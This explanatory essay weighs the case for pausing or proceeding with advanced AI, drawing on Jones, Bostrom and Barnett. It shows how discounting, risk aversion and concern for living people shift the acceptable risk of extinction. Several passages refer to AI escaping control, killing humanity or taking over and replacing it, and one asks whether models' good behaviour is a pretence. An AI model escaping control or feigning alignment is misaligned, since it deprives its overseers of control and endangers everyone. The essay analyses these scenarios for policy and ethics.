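# How discounting, risk aversion and concern for living people change the case for pausing or proceeding with AI

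## The decision and the three value judgements behind it

In debates about its risks, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually means systems that match or outperform people at most intellectual work. Such systems might greatly speed up medical progress and economic growth, but many researchers think they could also escape human control and kill everyone. Governments and companies therefore have to choose whether to pause (deliberately delay or stop the technology) or proceed (develop and deploy it without deliberate delay).

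Most of the public argument is about the catastrophe probability, the chance that deploying advanced AI kills everyone. That probability matters a great deal, but two people can agree that it is 30%, agree on what AI would bring if all went well, and still want opposite policies. One of them may care less about benefits that arrive late, be less willing to gamble with a life that is already decent, or care more about the generations who would never be born. In a small literature, economists and philosophers take the catastrophe probability as given and work out how much the choice depends on these value judgements.

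### The cutoff rule

Write p for the catastrophe probability, and set the value of the future at zero if everyone dies. Proceeding is then worth (1 − p) times the value of success. Someone who wants the highest expected value should proceed when

(1 − p) × value with successful AI > value without AI

Rearranging gives the risk cutoff, the highest catastrophe probability at which it still makes sense to proceed:

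risk cutoff = 1 − (value without AI ÷ value with successful AI)

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) uses this rule with the total welfare of society as the measure of value, so a planner adopts AI whenever the one-time risk of extinction is below the cutoff. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) measures value in years of life instead. He starts from hazard rates, the chance per year of dying for someone still alive, which are m₀ without AI and m₁ after a success. At a constant hazard rate m, a person lives 1/m more years on average. If each year has quality q₀ without AI and q₁ with it, the two values are q₀/m₀ and q₁/m₁. The cutoff is still one minus the ratio of the first value to the second, which here equals 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀).

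That ratio combines a forecast of what AI would do with a judgement of how much that would be worth, and people who share the forecast can still disagree about the worth. The ratio does not include the probability of catastrophe. The rule compares proceeding now with never proceeding. If a pause would lead to safer AI later, the value of that later AI belongs in the "value without AI" term, which lowers the cutoff.

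A made-up example, far simpler than any published model, shows how the judgement of worth can change the decision. Suppose everyone alive has 40 years left without AI and would have 80 if AI succeeded, and p is 30%. If every year counts equally, the cutoff for p is 1 − 40/80, or 50%. Proceeding gives an expected 56 years, compared with 40 without AI, so proceeding is better. Each of the next three changes is enough on its own to reverse that answer, without changing p or either lifespan. The same kind of reversal occurs in Jones's published model as risk aversion rises, and in Bostrom's as people discount the future more.

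### Caring less about what comes later

Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. Modellers write it as a yearly rate, ρ. At ρ = 3%, a year of life 40 years from now counts for about 30% of a year now, and one 80 years away for about 9%. The 40 years without AI shrink to 23.3 discounted years, and the 80 years with it to 30.3, so the gain from the gamble falls from 40 years to seven. The cutoff drops to about 23%, below the assumed 30% risk, and the advice becomes not to proceed. The advice changes when ρ reaches roughly 2.1%.

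Discounting does this because the gain in the example comes late. If success instead made the same 40 years twice as good from the first day, discounting would shrink both sides of the comparison in proportion, and the cutoff would stay at 50%. So discounting does not always favour caution, and Bostrom finds cases in which it favours an earlier launch.

People discount the future for other reasons too, and it is easy to smuggle those in under the same percentage. One is that people will probably be richer later, so an extra pound will do them less good. Economists combine this with pure time preference in the Ramsey formula, which goes back to a 1928 paper on saving by the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

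r = δ + ηg

Here r is the rate at which society discounts future consumption, and δ is pure time preference (the ρ of the AI models). The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With η = 1 and growth of 2% a year, the ηg term adds two percentage points to r, even if δ is zero.

Pure time preference, or impatience, accounts for only 0.5 percentage points of the British government's current 3.5% discount rate. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the UK Treasury, attribute another 2 points to growth and 1 to catastrophic risk. For health, the Treasury uses 1.5%, on the argument that the growth term is irrelevant there. Freeman and Groom would end the separate rate and convert health into money instead. They note that the results hardly change if the assumed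 money value of health then rises by 2% a year. A rate meant for money may not suit calculations that value years of life directly, as in the example above.

The chance of dying also gets mixed into the discount rate. A person may prefer good things early because she might not be around later, but Bostrom leaves this reason out of the discount rate because his hazard rates already cover mortality. Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* allows the rate to include a background risk of extinction, such as the 0.1% a year that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed in his 2007 review of climate policy. The rate should not include a risk that the decision itself creates, because the cutoff rule already includes that risk as p, and adding it to ρ would count it twice.

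### Which rates experts defend

Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible", though he kept a term for it in his mathematics. Economists have never fully agreed with him. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey, conducted mostly in 2014, of scholars who had published on social discounting. Of these, 180 gave a figure for society's rate of pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, and 38% of answers were between 0 and 0.1%. The median was 0.5%, but a long tail of higher answers raised the mean to 1.1%.

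Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers and got a median of 0.075%. Only 14 philosophers answered that question, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Many respondents were unwilling to give numbers, and we can probably learn more about the discipline from that than from the median.

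More recent official advice stays in the same low range. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites 0 to 1% as plausible and uses 0.5%. In their 2026 review, Freeman and Groom narrowed the plausible values to 0 or 0.5% and recommended keeping 0.5%, but conceded that there are few good estimates of public preferences. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, had urged the review to adopt zero.

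Put into the example, these rates give the following cutoffs.

| Rate of pure time preference | ρ per year | Cutoff in the example | Choice at p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' commonest answer (Drupp and colleagues) | 0% | 50% | Proceed |
| Philosophers' median (Nesje and colleagues) | 0.075% | 49% | Proceed |
| Economists' median (Drupp and colleagues) | 0.5% | 45% | Proceed |
| Economists' mean (Drupp and colleagues) | 1.1% | 39% | Proceed |
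| Rate used in the example | 3% | 23% | Do not proceed |
| Economists' highest answer (Drupp and colleagues) | 8% | 4% | Do not proceed |

Time preference alone would therefore not reverse the choice at the rates most of these experts defend. A rate of 3% does reverse it. Bostrom labels 1.5% low, 3% medium and 5% high.

That is less damaging to the 3% figure than it looks, because Drupp and colleagues asked for a rate for public projects whose effects last more than a century, where most of those affected are not yet alive. In the example, each person discounts the later years of their own life, so the classic objection to pure time preference, that it treats people as mattering less because of when they were born, does not apply. Neglecting one's own old age may still be imprudent, but that is a different objection, and a government might reasonably defer to how people feel about it.

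The arguments for a positive discount rate between generations also do not fully apply to choices within one person's life. Beard and Kaczmarek discuss the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's idea of discounting for kinship: the next generation are our children, later ones are more distant relatives, and a community may care most for its closest kin. Mogensen grants that this argument depends on distance in the family tree, and no such distance separates a person from their own eightieth year. Another argument, based on equality, is that later people will probably be richer and so have weaker claims on us. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that some future people will be badly off, and that it is wrong to discount their welfare because their contemporaries are doing well. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that those rich contemporaries are better placed to help them than we are. This debate is about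 fairness between people, and it gives no number for how a person should weigh next year against 2080.

### Disliking the gamble

Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them at once on tails. This is the gamble in the example at p = 50%. Someone who counts years equally would be indifferent between accepting and refusing it, so most people seem not to count years equally.

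Economists usually describe such preferences with constant relative risk aversion. The value of an amount x is

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

with the logarithm of x taking over when γ = 1. The parameter γ says how fast extra units lose value: doubling what a person already has divides the worth of one more unit by 2^γ. At γ = 0 every unit counts the same. At γ = 0.5 value grows with the square root, so that 80 years are worth only 1.41 times as much as 40. The cutoff in the example then falls from 50% to about 29%, and the choice flips, though only just.

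A square root is a rather strong assumption. Bostrom relies on health-economics estimates of γ for life-years between 0.15 and 0.35, which would leave the cutoff at 36 to 45%. But milder judgements lower the cutoff further when combined. A discount rate of 1.5% alone gives a cutoff of 35%, and Bostrom's central value of γ = 0.26 alone gives 40%. Together, with the curvature applied to discounted years, they give about 28%.

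The x in the formula can also stand for consumption instead of life-years. γ then measures risk aversion over consumption, which determines how much better a year gets when a person has more to spend in it, rather than how much better a life gets when it lasts longer. Jones uses this kind of risk aversion and considers values from about 1 to 3. He adds up the welfare of successive years, so apart from discounting, a second century counts for as much as the first, however steeply the value of extra money falls within each year. Longer lives and extinction risk are both measured in life gained or lost, and the diminishing value of money affects neither, which is why he describes them as being "in the same units".

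A person could therefore be very cautious about trading safety for wealth and quite bold about trading it for extra years. A statement that somebody "has a γ of 2" is useless until one knows which γ it is. (The one over consumption also does the job of η in the Ramsey formula, where Drupp and colleagues found a median of 1 among economists.)

### Who counts

The remaining judgement is whose lives to count. A person-affecting view considers only how things go for people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide about AI, including children born next year regardless of that decision. On this view, people who never exist because of extinction have lost nothing. An impersonal view also counts possible future people, so the loss from extinction includes all later generations as well as the people it kills.

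So far the example has been person-affecting. To make it impersonal, suppose that later generations would enjoy a further 400 years of life for each person now alive, say five generations of today's size living 80 years each. They would enjoy those years with or without AI, unless the catastrophe happened. This adds 400 years to both outcomes in which humanity survives, giving 440 years without AI and 480 with it. The cutoff falls to about 8%.

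This reversal is much more robust than the one produced by the square root. About 53 further life-years per person, less than one generation, would be enough to lower the cutoff to 30%. But the reversal assumes that AI would leave later lives unchanged. If success also doubled the length of those lives, the comparison would be 440 years against 880, and the cutoff would return to 50%. An impersonal view favours caution when the future is long and mostly secure without AI, but it need not when AI would transform that future or when humanity might not survive without it.

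Jones notes that his model treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies, since each individual faces the same odds either way. He adds that many people feel the two should not be treated as equivalent, and that taking this feeling seriously could mean lower cutoffs. On an impersonal view, one reason to treat them differently is that the survivors of the first disaster would still have descendants.

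Discounting can also remove most of the weight given to those descendants. If the 400 later years arrive at one a year, beginning 80 years from now, they are worth about three years today at ρ = 3%. Adding them to both sides lowers the discounted cutoff only from 23% to 21%. Someone who holds an impersonal view but discounts everyone's welfare at 3% will therefore reach almost the same answer as someone who leaves out future generations.

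## Future generations against people dying now: Bostrom in 2003 and Barnett in 2026

On an impersonal view, a few more generations can be enough to turn a case for proceeding into a case for caution, and humanity could have vastly more. Bostrom tried to count them in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* and concluded that safety should come before speed. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, argued in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) that this reasoning should not decide what to do about AI, because people alive now are dying of things that AI might cure. The longtermists he opposes hold that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today.

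### Why a small risk can outweigh a long delay

Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it. A civilisation that settled other star systems could turn some of that energy into worthwhile lives, so each year of delay in settling them means a year's worth of such lives never happen. Bostrom supposes about 10^13 stars in our local supercluster of galaxies and 10^10 people living around each, or 10^23 people at a time. If each life lasts a century, delaying settlement by one second means about 30 trillion fewer lives. The number would be far higher if it included minds running on computers.

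A total utilitarian wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing and does not mind whose it is or when it comes. Such a person might conclude that technology should advance as fast as possible. Bostrom draws a different conclusion, because a delay wastes only a slice of the future while extinction wastes all of it. If the usable resources last T years, then

share of the future lost to a delay of D years = D ÷ T

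Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1% of the future, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom therefore claims that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Technology could realistically be held back only for years or decades, which is negligible by comparison. He advises utilitarians to minimise existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of potential.

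The 10^23 figure doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies both losses equally. A future with a millionth as many people would give the same 10 million years, provided it lasted as long. The expansion of the universe is also carrying galaxies permanently out of reach, but Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at only about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, a percentage point of existential risk would be worth roughly 50 million years of delay.

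The comparison assumes that nothing else kills humanity in the meantime, so it isn't advice to wait 10 million years. If the background chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, the rate in Stern's climate review, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. At that rate, just ten years of waiting would cancel the percentage point gained by the wait.

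*Astronomical Waste* also considers someone with a person-affecting view, for whom the answer depends on whether anyone alive now could live long enough to enjoy the settled universe. If nobody could, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person. Bostrom treats that as a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, very important but not a reason to ignore everything else. If some people could, because medicine had greatly extended their lives, they would lose a great deal from extinction but also risk losing it through delay, since anyone who dies before the technology arrives misses it. In either case, safety no longer automatically takes priority over speed. Bostrom returned to this case in 2026 with a model of when to launch superintelligence.

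### Barnett's case for people alive today

Barnett argues that hardly anyone would accept a ruinous war now because a calculation showed it would do more good than harm over the next billion years, and he thinks people are right to refuse. Even with plenty of data, researchers disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years. By comparison, he thinks we can foresee fairly well what AI could do for billions of living people through faster medical progress and economic growth. He is deeply reluctant to impose large, concrete harms on living people in exchange for speculative gains in the far future.

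Barnett also denies that AI threatens what Bostrom wanted to protect. An asteroid might end intelligent life on Earth, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and could settle the universe themselves. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but in his view it would not be the loss of 10^23 future lives.

With the far future set aside, living people's lives are at stake whether AI is delayed or not. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. He had made similar comparisons on the same forum in reply to Eevee's (2024) *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, which asked for objections to a group that campaigns to halt AI development. There he rejected a five-year delay that would cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points,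 but said he would seriously consider supporting a pause if five years cut it by ten.

### How much safety a year's delay has to buy

We can check those four answers against the number of people who would die during a delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or some 62 million a year, which is close to the 63 million that *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives for 2025. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so roughly 0.75% of them die each year. If successful AI would save them all, and every death counts equally, a year's delay must cut the probability of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points to break even, because each percentage point kills 1% of the living in expectation.

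This exchange rate is generous to the case for speed. If AI would save only half of those who die during the delay, a cut of 0.38 points is enough. It also treats everyone who dies during the delay as someone whom an immediate launch would have saved, when some of them would have died in the catastrophe instead. To allow for that, write N for the number of people alive, d for the deaths during a year's delay, and p and p′ for the catastrophe probability before and after it:

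expected deaths if AI launches now = p × N

expected deaths if AI launches in a year = d + p′ × (N − d)

The two are equal when p − p′ = (d ÷ N) × (1 − p′). With p′ at 30%, the break-even cut falls from 0.75 percentage points to about 0.53. The correction hardly matters when p′ is low, and the table below leaves it out.

| Trade | Deaths during the delay | Expected deaths avoided | Break-even cut in risk | Barnett's answer |
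|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year for 10 points | 62 million | 820 million | 0.75 points | Accept |
| 10 years for 1 point | 620 million | 82 million | 7.5 points | Refuse |
| 5 years for 10 points | 310 million | 820 million | 3.75 points | Probably accept |
| 5 years for 0.001 points | 310 million | 82,000 | 3.75 points | Refuse |

All four answers are what we would expect from someone who counts the deaths of living people equally. The cases are also easy, since even in the closest one the delay avoids more than two and a half times as many deaths as it allows. Barnett refuses a year of delay for 0.1 points and would probably accept one for 2, so his own exchange rate must lie somewhere in that wide range.

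He overstates the death toll of a long delay. He writes that a decade would mean "nearly a billion people" die who might otherwise have been saved. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die in ten years, including deaths from accidents and violence as well as from the disease and ageing he has in mind. Ritchie and Mathieu report that UN projections show yearly deaths rising for decades, but a billion deaths in ten years would require an average of 100 million a year, over 50% more than now. The error doesn't change his verdict, because he is rejecting a delay that offers a cut of one point, and the break-even cut for a decade is 7.5 points at the present death rate and about 12 on his figure.

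Bostrom's total utilitarian would accept that same offer, since they would wait a million times as long for one percentage point less risk. The two can agree about the risk and how the delay would change it, but still give opposite answers because they count different people.

### What discounting does to the ten million years

Counting future generations does not commit anyone to Bostrom's figure, because it also depends on having no pure time preference at all. Suppose a delay raises humanity's chance of survival from 99% to 100% and pushes the whole future back by D years without otherwise changing it. At a yearly rate ρ, pushing the future back multiplies its value by e^(−ρD). Waiting is worthwhile as long as that factor stays above 0.99, which gives

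longest worthwhile delay ≈ 0.01 ÷ ρ

| Rate of pure time preference | Longest delay worth one point | Ten years for one point? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Over 10 million years (Bostrom's figure) | Accept |
| 0.075% (philosophers' median) | 13 years | Accept |
| 0.1% | 10 years | About even |
| 0.5% (economists' median) | 2 years | Refuse |
| 1.1% (economists' mean) | 11 months | Refuse |
| 3% | 4 months | Refuse |

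Even an annual rate ρ of 0.1%, which most economists would call very low, cuts the figure from 10 million years to ten years. To keep the figure at 10 million years, ρ would have to be about one billionth per year.

The crossover for Barnett's ten-year trade falls between the medians for philosophers and economists. Two people could give full moral standing to future generations and agree on every forecast, yet disagree about the trade because one discounts at 0.075% and the other at 0.5%. They would agree about his one-year trade, since ten points are worth a delay of 21 years at 0.5% and three and a half years even at 3%. The table leaves out the value of life during the wait. If a year without AI is half as good as a year with it, the acceptable delays roughly double and the crossover moves to about 0.2%.

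Over very long periods, though, a fixed discount rate has consequences that few people would defend. At 1% a year, 10^23 lives beginning about 5,300 years from now count for as much as one life today. Habryka, commenting in the thread Eevee started, objected that at about 0.5% our distant ancestors should have preferred a slightly better meal to the existence of present civilisation. David Manheim called the problem "candy bar extinction", because a candy bar now outweighs preventing certain extinction if the extinction is far enough in the future. Both examples are reasons not to apply a fixed rate between generations, even one that looks modest over a decade.

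### Whether the far future is too uncertain to count

Barnett argued in 2024 that even someone who gives all generations equal weight should discount the future a little, because forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. He does not rest his case on pure time preference. When Habryka criticized fixed discount rates, Barnett agreed there was a decent case against them and suggested tying the rate to how fast the world is changing. The rate would rise until general AI arrived and fall once technology levelled off. Habryka said this was roughly what he would propose if he had to use a discount rate.

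They still disagree about whether anything we do now could last. Many longtermists expect a lock-in, a point after which values or institutions stop changing and the future becomes predictable for a very long time. Barnett finds the idea speculative. He may be right, but extinction would be permanent even without a lock-in. Though we have no idea what people will want in a million years, we can be fairly sure that if everyone dies this century, no people will exist then. Uncertainty about the far future is therefore a good objection to claims that some policy will improve it, but a much weaker objection to the claim that extinction would remove humans from it.

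Charlie Guthmann raised a different difficulty for Bostrom in a reply to Barnett's post. The argument from 10^23 lives assumes those lives would be good on balance, which is also a forecast. But Guthmann thought some questions about the future are easier to answer than others. An observer five million years ago could not have described a world with humans in it, but might have guessed that humans would end up dominant and that chimpanzees would decline.

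He also accused Barnett of applying his doubts to only one side, arguing that someone who professes ignorance about the harms cannot treat the benefits as guaranteed. Barnett has a partial answer, since the cures he hopes for would come within decades. But a world that AI is rapidly transforming may be much harder to forecast than a housing market. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with Barnett, suggests that if AI made economic growth ten times faster, we might be able to predict only years ahead instead of a few decades. The cures might then be too far off to predict.

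Barnett responds to the permanence of human extinction by arguing that AIs would replace humans. David Denkenberger objected that this works only if a universe run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by humans, because any real difference would extend across the whole future. Barnett replied that preventing a takeover now might only postpone it, in which case only a somewhat longer period of human control is at stake. Denkenberger agreed that humans will probably lose control eventually, but not that this is certain. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping control for good, and an AI future would be worthless, that chance multiplied by 10^23 lives is still worth 10^14 lives, about 12,000 times the present population.

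Barnett distrusts this kind of multiplication. In 2024 he compared it to Pascal's mugging, a philosophical puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous prize outweighs every other consideration. He and Denkenberger could therefore agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about whether to act on them. Toby Tremlett raised the more practical problem that AI might help somebody make a biological weapon that killed everyone before machines could keep the power stations running, in which case nothing would replace humanity.

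### Barnett's values and his forecasts

In comments elsewhere, Barnett concedes that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. He separately objects to the claim that, however low the risk, potential future people outweigh everyone alive. He calls that view "ghastly" because it treats billions of existing people as a rounding error, and says he would reject it even if he thought the risk were higher.

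He also thinks most people share his priorities. He cites low birth rates, the way people spend their money, and a study by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. More of them did when asked to consider the long-term consequences, so the evidence about what people would think on reflection is mixed. Guthmann did not see why the majority's habits should settle a moral question.

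Barnett forecasts that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would not meaningfully reduce the risk. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them at scale, found the faults and fixed them. He expects the same of AI, and notes that language models have become better at doing what users want and at keeping to safety guidelines. In January 2026 he saw no empirical reason to think that this good behaviour was a pretence. New evidence could change that judgement more easily than any other part of his case.

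With other forecasts, his values would support a pause. Suppose the rate of safety progress is 10% a year, meaning that each year of waiting cuts the probability of catastrophe by a tenth. If that probability starts at 30%, the first year of delay lowers it by three percentage points, four times the break-even reduction of about 0.75 points. If it starts at 2%, the first year lowers it by only 0.2 points, and waiting loses more lives than it saves. If it starts below about 0.75%, a year's delay would lose more lives than it saved even if it removed the risk completely.

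Some of Barnett's opponents have different forecasts. In the 2024 thread, Søren Elverlin and Greg Colbourn both said that a five-year delay would cut the risk by around ten percentage points or more. If they are right, Barnett's own trade-off would justify a pause, and he told Elverlin that this was a reasonable point of disagreement.

Someone who shared Barnett's forecasts but counted all future lives without discounting could still want to wait. Suppose a year's delay lowered the risk by just 0.01 percentage points. Among living people, that would avoid 820,000 expected deaths but lead to 62 million others. On Bostrom's count, the same reduction in risk would justify about 100,000 years of delay. Even if the risk were low, this person would therefore support Barnett's policy only if delay did practically nothing for safety or made things worse.

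The history of aeroplanes and lifts gives only limited support to that last possibility. A commenter called titotal agreed with Barnett that society learns to handle a technology as it spreads, but observed that learning is harder when the change is very quick. That is a reason to keep deploying AI gradually, and it is hard to reconcile with speeding it up. Investigators can also learn from air crashes because each crash leaves most of the population alive. People can learn from deploying AI in the same way only if its dangerous failures first appear in forms that people survive.

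## Jones's growth model and the effect of risk aversion

In the cases so far, successful AI has mostly meant longer lives. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which Jones circulated in 2023 and published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, successful AI makes people much richer but doesn't lengthen their lives. Jones uses the model to calculate how large a chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for that wealth. The answer depends greatly on γ, which here means risk aversion over consumption.

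### When to switch the AI off

Jones imagines an AI that society can run for as many years as it likes and then switch off. Each year of use makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate g, which he sets at 10%. (The United States has averaged 2% for the past 150 years.) Each year also brings a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years,

consumption per person: c = c₀e^(gT)

chance of survival: e^(−δT)

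where c₀ is consumption today. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Society chooses T, rolls the dice, and if it survives it consumes c in every year that follows.

Let u(c) be the worth of a year of life to someone who consumes c, and let death be worth zero. For N people with pure time preference ρ, an endless run of such years is worth N × u(c) ÷ ρ, so

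expected welfare = e^(−δT) × N × u(c) ÷ ρ

One more year of AI adds gc to each person's consumption, and each extra dollar is worth u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. The same year adds a chance δ of losing u(c) altogether. Society should carry on while the gain, g × u′(c)c, exceeds the loss, δ × u(c), which means it should stop when

v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c)c) = g ÷ δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, based on a value of statistical life of about $10 million, the sum the US pays to prevent one expected death. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life, about six times the $40,000 or so that the average American consumes in a year. A year of life is worth more than a year's consumption because the first few thousand dollars, which buy food and shelter, do far more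 good than the last few, whereas v(c) would be 1 if every dollar did equal good.

With v at 6, a 1% chance of death is as bad as a permanent 6% cut in consumption. A year of AI raises consumption by 10%, so it is worth using if δ is 1%. If δ is 2%, the risk is as bad as a 12% cut, and society should leave the AI off. The gain and the risk balance when δ is about 1.7%.

### From 40 years to four and a half

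As people get richer, v rises, and γ controls how fast. Jones uses the formula for constant relative risk aversion given earlier, plus a constant chosen so that v is 6 today for any γ. If today's average American consumption is set to 1, the formulas are as follows.

| γ | Worth of a year, u(c) | The same in years of consumption, v(c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 6 + ln c |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 7c − 1 |
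| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.5c² − 0.5 |

At δ = 1%, g ÷ δ is 10, so society runs the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. With γ = 1 (log utility), ln c has to reach 4, so consumption must grow to 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years of 10% growth and carries a 33% risk of extinction. With γ = 2, v reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, so society stops after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

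The next table adds two further values of δ to the two that Jones worked out.

| Extinction risk per year of AI | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% total risk | 11 years, 5% | 5.7 years, 3% |
| 1% (Jones) | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% | 2.4 years, 2% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years, 10% | 11 months, 1.4% | 6 months, 0.7% |
| 2% (Jones) | Never start | Never start | Never start |

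In this model, people who disagree about γ agree about whether to begin but disagree about when to stop. They agree about beginning because they all start with v at 6. The yearly danger, δ, matters at least as much as γ, since raising it from 1% to 2% cuts the time before stopping from 40 years to zero, even for the least risk-averse of the three. Jones says his values for δ are "completely made up", so neither row is a forecast.

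Making the AI safer does not necessarily lower the total risk people should accept. In the model with γ = 1, if the yearly extinction risk, δ, is halved to 0.5%, society should run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction in return for consumption about 1.2 million times today's. However small δ is, the total risk society should accept is at most about 5.4% with γ = 2 and stays below 3% with γ = 3.

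If nobody can stop the AI partway, society must choose between the full 40 years at a 33% risk and no AI at all. With γ = 1, the average year is worth 6 without AI and an expected 6.7 with it, so society should accept the gamble. With γ = 2, the gamble is worth 4.7, so society should refuse. Even with γ = 1, the expected gain is only 12%, despite the prospect of a 55-fold rise in living standards.

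### A ceiling on how good life can get

When γ is greater than 1, utility approaches an upper limit as consumption rises. With γ = 2, the limit is 7. Life is worth 6 at today's consumption, 6.5 at twice that and 6.9 at ten times. Unlimited consumption would raise the value of life only from 6 to 7, so if consumption would otherwise stay where it is, someone with these preferences should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get it. With γ = 3, the limit is 6.5 and the most they should accept is one in 13. Log utility has no upper limit, so, as Jones points out, someone with it should take any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. He finds this conclusion unappealing.

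In a 2025 talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones explained the ceiling by saying that he doesn't need a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone, but would like more days to enjoy living in the Bay Area. Considering the one-in-three gamble, he concluded that "I'm not log utility at all".

But his examples all involve more of something he already owns. An economy that grew 55-fold would also produce things nobody can buy today. Houlden's 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post, "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk", discusses this objection, which comes from the economist Philip Trammell. Someone with infinite wealth now can probably live better than someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago, because medicines, foods and electronics have improved. New products might therefore raise the ceiling on utility. If AI raised it from 7 to 10 in the γ = 2 case,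 the largest risk people should accept for unlimited wealth would rise from 14% to 40%. Estimates of γ cannot rule this out, because they describe how people value extra money to spend on existing goods.

### Why the discount rate drops out

Neither the discount rate ρ nor N appears in the stopping rule. If people survive, they get the same consumption every year for ever; otherwise they lose all of those years. A higher discount rate therefore shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so someone who discounts at 5% should stop the AI on the same day as someone who discounts at 0.1%.

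N cancels for a similar reason. Counting future generations makes extinction worse, but those generations would also all enjoy the higher consumption. The dispute between Bostrom and Barnett over who counts therefore makes no difference here. Of the three value judgements, only risk aversion over consumption can change the answer.

Discounting drops out here because the model is simplified. If the riches came decades after the danger, an impatient society would see less reason to run the risk. Discounting matters when consumption changes over time, and also in Jones's second model, where AI lengthens lives as well.

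### Rich and poor

The rule sets the same stopping level of consumption for everyone with the same γ, so poorer people start further below it. At γ = 2 and δ = 1%, that level is about $63,000 a year. An average American needs 4.5 years of AI to reach it. Someone who consumes half as much needs 11.5 years and should accept a total risk of 11%. Anyone already above $63,000 should not want the AI switched on.

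At δ = 2% the stopping point falls to about $34,000. The average American now wants no AI, but the person on $20,000 still wants more than five years of it, at a total risk of about 10%. They agree about the danger and have the same γ, so they disagree only because one is poorer. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that an extra thousand dollars is worth much more to a poor person, so poor countries may be more willing than rich ones to accept the risk.

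The formula is calibrated to the average American and becomes unreliable at much lower incomes. With γ = 2, it gives life zero value at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and a negative value below that. With γ = 3, this happens at about $11,000. Many people live on less and plainly want to go on living. These are the people who are supposed to be most willing to take the gamble. The formula also assumes that the growth reaches them.

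Some evidence goes against the pattern even at higher incomes. In the model, a 1% rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life by γ + 1/v per cent, which is 1.2% when γ = 1 and 2.2% when γ = 2. Hammitt and Robinson (2011) report in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* that US regulators typically assume a 1% rise in income over time adds only 0.4 to 0.6% to the value of a statistical life. Taken literally, that would put γ well below 1 and make poorer people more cautious than richer ones, because they would value a year of life at more years of consumption. At 0.5%, someone with a tenth of the average income would value a year of life at 19 years of consumption. Hammitt and Robinson consider figures in this range implausible for much poorer populations, so Jones may well be right about the direction of the difference, but his formula probably exaggerates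 its size.

### Allowing for ordinary growth

In Jones's model, consumption stays constant unless the AI is running. Houlden lets it grow at 2% a year without AI, and also spreads the risk over the years of use. At 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the best running time with γ close to 1 drops from 37 years to 15. The first figure is 37 rather than 40 because Houlden uses γ = 1.01. With γ = 2 or 3, society should never switch the AI on under Houlden's assumptions. The change is much smaller if AI would bring 30% growth, since 2% is small by comparison.

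Once ordinary growth is in the model, the discount rate no longer cancels. For γ = 1 the stopping rule becomes

v(c) = (g − g₀) ÷ δ − g₀ ÷ ρ

where g₀ is growth without AI. With Houlden's growth and risk figures the right-hand side is 8 − 0.02/ρ. At ρ = 5% society runs the AI for 16 years, close to Houlden's result. At 2% it runs it for ten, and at 1% or below it never starts. Extinction would destroy a future that was going to get richer anyway, and patient people give that future more weight. A difference in ρ of one percentage point can therefore reverse the decision to begin, even among people who all have log utility.

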